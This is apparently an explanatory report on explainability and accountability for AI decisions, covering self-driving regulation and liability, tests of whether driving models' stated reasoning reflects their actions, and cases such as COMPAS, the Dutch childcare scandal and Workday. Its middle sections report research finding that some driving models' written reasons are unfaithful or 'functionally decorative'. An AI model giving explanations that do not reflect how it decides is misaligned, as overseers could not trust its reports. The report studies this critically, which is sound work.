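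The United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules for much of the world has been preparing a regulation on automated driving systems. Its expert group approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. The regulation would take effect in 2027 at the earliest. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, record data, monitor their cars in use and report safety problems to the authorities. An older UN regulation, in force since 2021, already requires cars that keep themselves in lane without the driver's attention to record when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over.

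Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, companies and responsible managers can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information, the kind of conduct that got Cruise into trouble. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future harm, not to assign blame. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

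The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for small production runs. Manufacturers must record data, report serious incidents and show how they manage safety. The AI Act mostly leaves cars to these vehicle laws, although it requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, might help some borrowers but does not cover driving software.

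None of these rules entitles an injured person to an explanation of what the car did. Under them, the information goes to regulators, who may publish some of it. In Britain, the victim may not need an explanation to get compensation, because a 2018 law makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Elsewhere, an injured person who wants to know what happened may have to sue.

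### How software evidence affects liability

US federal law bars victims from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages, so they need the company's own records. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how important those records can be.

In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

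The car had sent crash data to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla said it couldn't find the file. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer. Their lawyers used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected the parked SUV and failed to warn the driver. They also argued that Tesla should not have let people use Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for, and that its marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

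In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury could reach this verdict without knowing how Autopilot's neural networks recognised an SUV. The recovered data helped establish what the system had detected and what it did next. Most of the case against Tesla concerned people's decisions, such as where to allow Autopilot and what to tell drivers about it. A detailed account of the networks' calculations would have added little on those points. It could matter more if a car failed to detect someone and the jury had to decide whether a better design would have detected them.

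If a driverless taxi hurt a passenger or pedestrian, there would be no driver in the car to share the blame with the company. The company could still blame another motorist, as Cruise could, or a contractor's remote worker.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that can't explain its driving software may therefore find it harder to defend in court.

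## Do the explanations that driving models produce reflect how they decide?

An end-to-end driving network may not log labels like the ones that helped investigators explain Uber's crash, so researchers have tried other ways to find out what it responds to. Some highlight the parts of the camera image that seem to have affected the steering. Others train the model to give its reasons in words. Engineers and courts could use either kind of explanation if it accurately described how the model decides, but both methods can easily produce plausible explanations that are inaccurate.

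### Highlighted images

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from dashboard-camera video. The network divides each frame into a grid of 200 cells and gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the information from each cell by that cell's weight before calculating the steering, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Colouring the frame by weight produces an attention map. On three datasets, the network predicted human steering about as accurately as one without these weights.

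The maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, as a person would hope. But a high weight on an area shows only that its information reached the rest of the network, not that the rest of the network used it. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network passes on information from such an area because it could contain a sign, but the information may turn out not to matter.

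To find out which areas highlighted on the maps mattered, researchers blacked out each one in turn and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. In one dataset 62% of the areas had no real effect, and in another 58%, so most of what the original maps highlighted did not explain the model's steering.

Blacking out one area at a time can also miss real influences. If a lane marking and a guardrail both show that the road bends, the network may still steer correctly when only one of them is hidden. Removal tests of credit reasons have the same weakness.

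### Reasons written by onlookers

A passenger can't learn from a bright patch over a traffic light that the car is stopping because the light is red. To provide explanations in words, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, created BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 videos with over 77 hours of human driving. They asked paid annotators to imagine they were driving instructors and write down what each driver did and why. One annotator wrote that a car was moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". BDD-X is still a standard benchmark for explainable driving, according to *X-Blocks* (2026).

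The annotators were guessing at the drivers' reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call such accounts rationalizations, which justify behaviour from the outside. They wanted their model to produce introspective explanations, which draw on the internal state of the network that controls the car.

The researchers first trained a controller network to set the car's acceleration and direction, then trained a text generator to explain the controller's actions. In one version, the generator used the controller's own attention map. In another, it had a separate map and was penalized during training when that map differed from the controller's. In a third version, nothing tied the generator's attention to the controller's, so it produced rationalizations.

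Human judges then rated the explanations for 250 video clips. They accepted 66.0% from the version with the penalty, 64.0% from the unlinked version and 62.4% from the version that shared the controller's map. The best version beat the unlinked one by only five clips, and the version tied most closely to the controller scored lowest. The ratings don't show whether any of the explanations were faithful, because the judges checked whether a sentence was correct for the video, and a correct sentence could have nothing to do with what the controller had used.

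Researchers still score explanations against human labels. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that chooses among four actions and 21 reasons. It feeds the chosen action into the part that picks the reasons, and its score depends on getting both right. This is stricter than scoring the action alone, because it catches correct decisions paired with wrong reasons. But the model picks its reasons after the action, so the reasons can't have influenced the action. Using the action as an input also makes it easier to find a reason that sounds right.

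### Reasoning that comes before the path

A vision-language-action model can write its reasons before it produces a path. How much the text can affect the path depends on how the two are connected.

AutoVLA, a research model, writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with codes for short movements, so each movement can depend on the text. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a one-sentence reason, and a separate path generator then works from the language network's internal state. Another research model, ORION, answers a series of questions about the scene, but its path generator receives a numerical summary instead of the words. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a design in which the text and the path come from the same visual information, and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. Writing full sentences is too slow for real-time driving, which gives developers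 a practical reason to avoid making the path depend on them.

A model that writes "the light is red" before it stops the car might still have based its decision to stop on the camera images alone. Comparing the explanation with the action won't show whether the model used the explanation.

Researchers can test this by changing the explanation while keeping the scene the same, and seeing whether the path changes. They can also change the scene and see whether the explanation and the path change together.

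### Editing the reasoning

The broadest test of this kind so far is *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, October 2026). They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from one of Nvidia's datasets. For each scene, they edited the text the model had written and had the model produce a new path from the edited version.

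The researchers deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it, used a template to negate it, or pasted in a decision from another scene. For example, "nudge left" might become "nudge right", or a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian might become a statement that the way is clear.

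A model might react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of edit = distance(edited path, original path) − distance(paraphrased path, original path)

The distance is the average gap between matching points on the two paths. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average effects in metres.

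| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
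| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION were affected more by whether some normal text was present than by what it said. Changing the decision stated in ORION's text moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. These models probably react to missing text because they were trained with it, not because they relied on the reasons it gave.

Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of decision. Rewriting the decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, but blanking every camera is an extreme change to compare against. Rewriting the decision also moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, which could put a car in the wrong lane.

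Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. The model's own sentence therefore seems to have added little to what the path generator already had, although a wrong sentence could push the car off its path.

A driving model is sometimes right to respond only weakly to false text. If the text says the way is clear and the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should brake anyway. But if the car would have braked whatever the text said, an engineer can't rely on the text to find out why it braked.

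### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to erase objects from the camera images, along with their shadows and reflections. They chose objects named in a model's own text as a reason for its action, such as a stopped truck. People checked the results and threw out scenes where traces remained, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The researchers did not run this test on ORION.

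When the models ran again on the edited images, none of the new texts referred to the removed object as if it were still there, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same. The main results include examples of these mismatches but no count of them.

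A simpler check compared the direction stated in the unedited text with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 Nvidia scenes. Alpamayo-R1's matched in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, about as often as a coin toss would.

The check may be unfair to Alpamayo, because its texts often describe small moves within a lane. A car that nudges right on a road that curves left can still end up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths on DriveLM ended about 7 metres apart, so many of them were probably turns at junctions, which are much easier to classify. Even so, an engineer who read "nudge left" in an Alpamayo log would learn almost nothing about which side the path ended on.

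AutoVLA's text usually matches the direction of the path, but changing the decision in the text has little effect on the path. The two may agree because the model produces both from the same images and navigation instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on the path but is a poor guide to its direction. A developer who ran only one of these tests could greatly overrate the model that did better on it.

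### Masking the inputs on a single scene

*CausalDriveBench*, published a month earlier, reached a harsher conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5 in a test on one scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated this while hiding the camera images, the record of the car's recent motion, or both. If the written reasoning controlled the car's path, the five alternatives should have produced five clearly different paths.

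| What the model could use besides the text | Effect of the text on OpenREAD | Effect of the text on Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and recent motion | None | None |
| Images only | None | None |
| Recent motion only | Some | None |
| Neither | Strong | None |

OpenREAD, another driving model, followed the reasoning text only when it had no images. Alpamayo-1.5 did not follow the text even when it had no other input. Removing the reasoning but keeping the images and motion record made no visible difference to Alpamayo-1.5's path and a small difference to OpenREAD's. The researchers call the reasoning "functionally decorative" in these models.

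One scene is too little evidence for this conclusion, and the researchers present the test only as an existence proof. Manalu and colleagues found that changing Alpamayo-1.5's text did move its path on average across 349 scenes. The text could still have made no difference in many of those scenes, and the green-light scene may be one of them. The two teams may also have inserted the text differently. The larger study is better evidence of how Alpamayo-1.5 usually behaves, but in both studies the model relied far more on its cameras than on its stated reasons.

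The rest of CausalDriveBench covers more scenes, but its 7,285 questions are instead about which things in a scene affect the car and what would happen if they changed. For example, a green light may be the reason a car is moving, while a parked van is easy to see but irrelevant. The best of the 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. The benchmark also has 1,000 cases in which a model must plan a new path for a changed scene described in words. ORION gave essentially its original path in 98.7% of these. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path appropriately in 48.7%.

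CausalDriveBench found that language and action are uncorrelated by comparing models with one another, so this result can't show whether any one model's path depends on its text. Showing that requires the editing and masking tests. Language models also helped produce the correct paths for the changed scenes, since nobody can record what a driver would have done in a scene that never happened.

### Training the reasoning and the path to agree

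One response is to reward a model during training when its path matches its reasoning. According to CausalDriveBench, Alpamayo-1.5's developers added such a reward after finding that rewarding good reasoning alone made the paths less accurate.

The results from Manalu and colleagues give some idea of whether this worked, because Alpamayo-R1 has the same design as Alpamayo-1.5 but did not go through this reward stage. Replacing the stated decision with one from another scene moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.07 metres and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.48 metres. Negating the decision moved them by 0.10 and 0.60 metres. The text seems to influence the path more in Alpamayo-1.5, though other parts of the extra training could also be responsible. The share of paths that followed the stated decision did not improve.

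The reward may also have made the model worse at answering questions. Alpamayo-1.5 answered only 36.9% of CausalDriveBench's questions correctly, while the general-purpose model it was built from answered 70.6%. The researchers suspect that the consistency reward taught it to give only the kinds of reasons that go with ordinary driving. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded good answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 percentage points below the model it was built from. The researchers' explanation is a guess based on three models with different training, since nobody has retrained the same model with and without the reward.

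Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. They argue that agreement between the text and the path is necessary for faithfulness but not enough, because the individual steps of the reasoning could be inconsistent or unrelated to the scene and still end in the right manoeuvre. They developed a method that trains models for faithfulness. On driving benchmarks, it improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over existing methods that reward agreement, and by 18% over training on path accuracy alone. Models trained with it drove about as well as those trained with the other methods. The 4% gain suggests that rewarding agreement already produces much of the faithfulness they measure, or that further improvement is difficult.

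### Replacing sentences with short instructions

*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a model that replaces sentences with two to six codes from a fixed list, such as "prepare to turn right", "slow down" and "yield to a hazard". The path generator can use both these codes and the images.

XPeng made the training labels from recorded drives. Software inferred what the driver had done from the driver's later movements. Several vision-language models then suggested reasons, and the system kept the one they agreed on most and converted the result into codes. During training, the path generator received the correct codes. Because these partly revealed what the driver was about to do, training strongly encouraged the path generator to use them.

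The table shows how far the predicted position was from the human driver's after six seconds, in metres.

| What the model produced before the path | Ordinary driving, error along the road | Lane changes, sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.35 | 1.62 |
| Full sentences | 3.50 | 0.77 |
| Short labels without paired reasons and actions | 3.29 | 0.71 |
| XPeng's codes | 3.09 | 0.65 |

The codes are also much faster to write. On a powerful data-centre chip, writing 80 pieces of text took about 280 to 307 milliseconds, depending on the length of the input, while writing six codes took 39 to 66. The system has to plan 12 times a second, which leaves about 83 milliseconds for each plan. At 25 mph, a car travels more than 3 metres while the system writes the longer text.

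These results show that the codes are useful for planning, so they are functional in Gammelli and Pavone's sense. The results don't establish that the path follows the codes. XPeng doesn't report what happens when someone changes "slow down" to "keep speed" and keeps the images the same. That test would be easier to run and interpret with a short list of codes than with free text.

The reasons in the codes were also assigned after the fact. "Slow down" comes from measurements of what the driver did, but models inferred "yield to a hazard" from the recording afterwards, with no more access to the driver's thoughts than BDD-X's annotators had. Even if the path follows the code exactly, the hazard might not be why the driving model chose that path.

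### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also study the network's internal numbers directly. This is difficult because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It takes a list of internal numbers x and rewrites it as a longer or differently arranged list z, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original:

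x ≈ Dz, with at most k entries of z above zero

The autoencoder learns a table of patterns, D, with one pattern for each entry in z. Because it can use only a few patterns at a time, it tends to learn patterns that each stand for something recognisable, such as a car ahead. Researchers call these patterns concepts, though some may not make sense to a person.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this to GTRS, an end-to-end driving model that scores many possible paths and picks the highest-scoring one. They inserted the autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where the network has combined its information about the scene and each path. The version they used had 256 concepts, with up to 64 active at once.

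To work out what a concept stood for, the researchers looked at the scenes that activated it most and traced its influence back to the camera image. One concept responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Several responded to a car ahead, and one of those also affected the model's score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often stop close behind each other at lights, so the model had apparently learned to treat a nearby car as a sign of a traffic light. De Haan and colleagues illustrated this kind of fault with the brake light, and it could matter when a car stops close ahead for some other reason. In a second model, hiding the rear camera had no effect on the concepts, which suggests that the model had never learned to use that camera.

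They then switched off three concepts by setting them to zero in every scene. They had noticed that one, number 177, lowered several of the model's scores and that the other two were closely related to it. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Driving score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
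| Keeping a safe time from collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Changing the concepts changed the driving, which is direct evidence of influence that a highlighted image doesn't provide. It also required no retraining. But the autoencoder doesn't rebuild the model's internal numbers perfectly, and inserting it had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496. Part of the improvement only made up for that loss, so the gain was 0.096 over the model with the autoencoder inserted but 0.069 over the original model. Because the rebuilding is imperfect, the concepts also describe a slightly altered version of the original model.

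The car also became more cautious. Its progress score fell by about 16%, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Whether this is an overall improvement depends on the relative weight of progress and safety in the benchmark.

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three concepts for their effect on the scores, not because they had found an error in how the network represented the road. Their result shows that engineers can improve a benchmark score by adjusting a network's internals, but not that they understood the fault. Switching off three random concepts instead would help show how much the choice mattered. The scores also come from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, so the next step would be to run the altered model in a simulator where other road users react to it, including scenes in which too much caution, such as stopping in fast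 traffic, is dangerous.

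## Which other high-stakes decisions are cited for the same reasons?

People who argue for explainable AI also cite decisions made by hospitals, criminal courts, welfare offices and employers, often using the same few cases. The cases differ in what people could not find out. Researchers could not interpret a neural network that predicted deaths, a defendant could not see a company's formula, parents did not know why officials suspected them, and job applicants still don't know whether software scored them.

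### Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project decided not to use the neural networks on patients.

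Another model in the project used rules that people could read, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about this pattern, and the doctors thought it was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

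Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do because they receive intensive care. Without it, 20% of them would die. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma. If the hospital sends them home because of that prediction, it removes the treatment that kept their risk low. The records show the risk under usual care, but the hospital needs to know the risk if it sends the patient home. De Haan and colleagues' driving networks failed because of a similar gap between what recordings show and what happens when someone acts differently.

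The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received extra care, so a network might have learned to send them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could change its single weight for asthma.

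Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an additive model of the same form as an explainable boosting machine. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy.

The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, as its graph showed. It predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph revealed a problem with the records, which listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients because staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal.

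A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But deleting it gives asthma no weight, which is probably still too low, and the doctor can't tell from the records how much to raise it because hospitals treated these patients so aggressively. The corrected model might also score worse on the old records, where asthma patients did die less often, so ordinary accuracy testing could rank the dangerous version higher.

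Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. They might not have questioned an equally wrong pattern that sounded medically sensible. The case is good evidence that a readable model can help experts check a system before they use it, but it does not show a black box harming patients, because the neural networks never reached the planned clinical trial.

Many current medical systems are harder to inspect in this way. By July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 authorized AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology. A model that analyzes scans takes pixels as input, so it has no curve for asthma that a doctor could correct. The FDA's list shows which devices companies may sell, not how often hospitals use them.

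US law gives some developers a reason to make their software's advice understandable. Under a 2016 statute, certain software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, so its developers generally need to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective.

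### Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend

COMPAS is a program that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime on a scale of 1 to 10. It uses answers to 137 questions, which either the defendant provides or officials take from criminal records, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

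Loomis argued that he could not challenge his scores because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, kept the weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including one that recorded 12 previous arrests, and could have corrected any mistakes. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

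But the court did limit how judges can use the scores. They must not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as decisive when considering whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge about four things:

- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weights the factors.
- Nobody had yet tested the tool's accuracy on a Wisconsin population.
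- Some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Officials need to keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.

Loomis could therefore dispute an arrest that never happened, but he couldn't find out how much each answer had raised his score or which mistakes would be worth correcting. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful, but not how far off a particular score might be. OQ's position with SCHUFA was much like Loomis's. If the European ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had applied to Loomis, Northpointe's claim of trade secrecy would not automatically have prevented disclosure.

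Northpointe's secrecy was the obstacle to explaining COMPAS scores, whether or not the formula was complicated. Predicting new arrests may not need a complicated formula. Rudin reports that three short rules using only age, sex and previous offences are about as accurate as COMPAS. The US Bureau of Prisons publishes the points for its own risk tool, PATTERN, so a federal prisoner can work out a score by hand.

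The better-known argument about COMPAS is over whether it is biased, and publishing the formula would not have settled it. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the scores were unfair to Black defendants. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) described the analysis of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They found that COMPAS correctly predicted whether someone would reoffend 61% of the time. The table shows their main results for reoffending within two years, counting medium and high scores as "higher risk".

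| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend but had been labelled higher risk, as a share of all who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended but had been labelled low risk, as a share of all who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, as a share of those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the two middle rows. COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants higher risk about twice as often as white defendants, and its mistakes about white defendants were more often in their favour. Northpointe replied with figures like those in the last row, arguing that the score is fair if a label means roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever a person's race.

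Both sides could be right about the numbers, because the four rows constrain one another. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, v is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then:

share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If Northpointe adjusted COMPAS so that v was 60% and m was 35% for both groups, it would still wrongly label as high risk 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 28% of the white ones, given the reoffending rates in the table. As long as those rates differ and predictions are imperfect, Northpointe can't make all three measures equal for both groups. An analysis by Corbett-Davies and colleagues in The Washington Post (2016) therefore traced the dispute to an ethical question about what fairness means, which a complete explanation of the model would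 not answer.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. This inflated the first and last rows of the table but did not affect the two error rates ProPublica emphasized. The figures also count people as reoffenders only if the police caught them, so unequal policing could distort all four rows.

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to consider COMPAS's secrecy and its use of gender and race, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place and set no national standard. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It still allows tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts about criminal activity. A tool like COMPAS,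 which relies heavily on criminal history, would probably count as high-risk rather than banned.

### Choosing which Dutch parents to investigate

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International describes the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials received no information about why the model had flagged an application.

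An official in that position has to guess what might be wrong, and can easily treat an ordinary mistake as a sign of fraud. Parents knew even less than the officials did. The tax authority accused thousands of them of fraud and demanded back whole years of allowance over errors as small as a missing signature. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice").

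The model caused only part of this. Officials began some of the harshest investigations, which targeted all the parents who used a particular childminding agency. The ruinous debts came from the tax authority's strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Explaining each score might have exposed the use of nationality much sooner and helped parents contest the suspicion, but it would not have reduced what a parent owed for a missing signature. Finding the cause required investigating the law, the courts and the tax authority as well as the software.

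In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million after finding that its use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. An earlier, separate court case concerned the secrecy of SyRI, a system that combined data from several government agencies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The government refused to disclose SyRI's risk model, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

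The Wisconsin court had responded to similar secrecy with written warnings. The Hague court's response protects citizens better, since a person whom SyRI flagged might never have known and so could not have disputed the data. The EU's AI Act also classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so they will be subject to the same postponed duties as credit scoring.

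Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems by building a readable model, a project described by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city used an explainable boosting machine with 15 features to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and excluded nationality, gender and age. An early version still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often. The developers corrected for this, but in a 2023 pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned it. The developers could see how each feature affected the model's output, but they had to count the errors in each group to discover the bias.

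### Screening job applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and didn't get any of them. Some of the rejections came within hours. He sued Workday in February 2023, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

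The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a Workday tool that extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, then rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The plaintiffs allege that Workday also trains its AI on employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

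The main dispute so far is about who is responsible. Workday says that employers choose which features to switch on and decide whom to reject. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an "agent" of employers that had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). That allowed the case against Workday to continue. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, leaving the case dependent on disparate impact.

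In June 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are in other states. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software used gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). None of these rulings found that Workday's tools discriminate.

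More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of its members. In the filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes, Workday says the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

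If applicants did equally badly without the AI, that would be only weak evidence that it didn't hold them back, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and 27 million job offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. A tool could noticeably reduce older people's chances, and nearly everyone would still experience the same rejection and silence. Detecting that would require the ages, scores and outcomes of many applicants, and Workday says the data it has handed over don't include ages.

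The plaintiffs need records of who received a score more urgently than an explanation of how the software calculates it. The explanation would become useful later, for example to show whether an employment gap lowers someone's rating.

A hearing on whether the applicants can sue as a group is due on March 9, 2027. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. If the court in this case agreed, the applicants suing over age could lose without anyone establishing what the software did.

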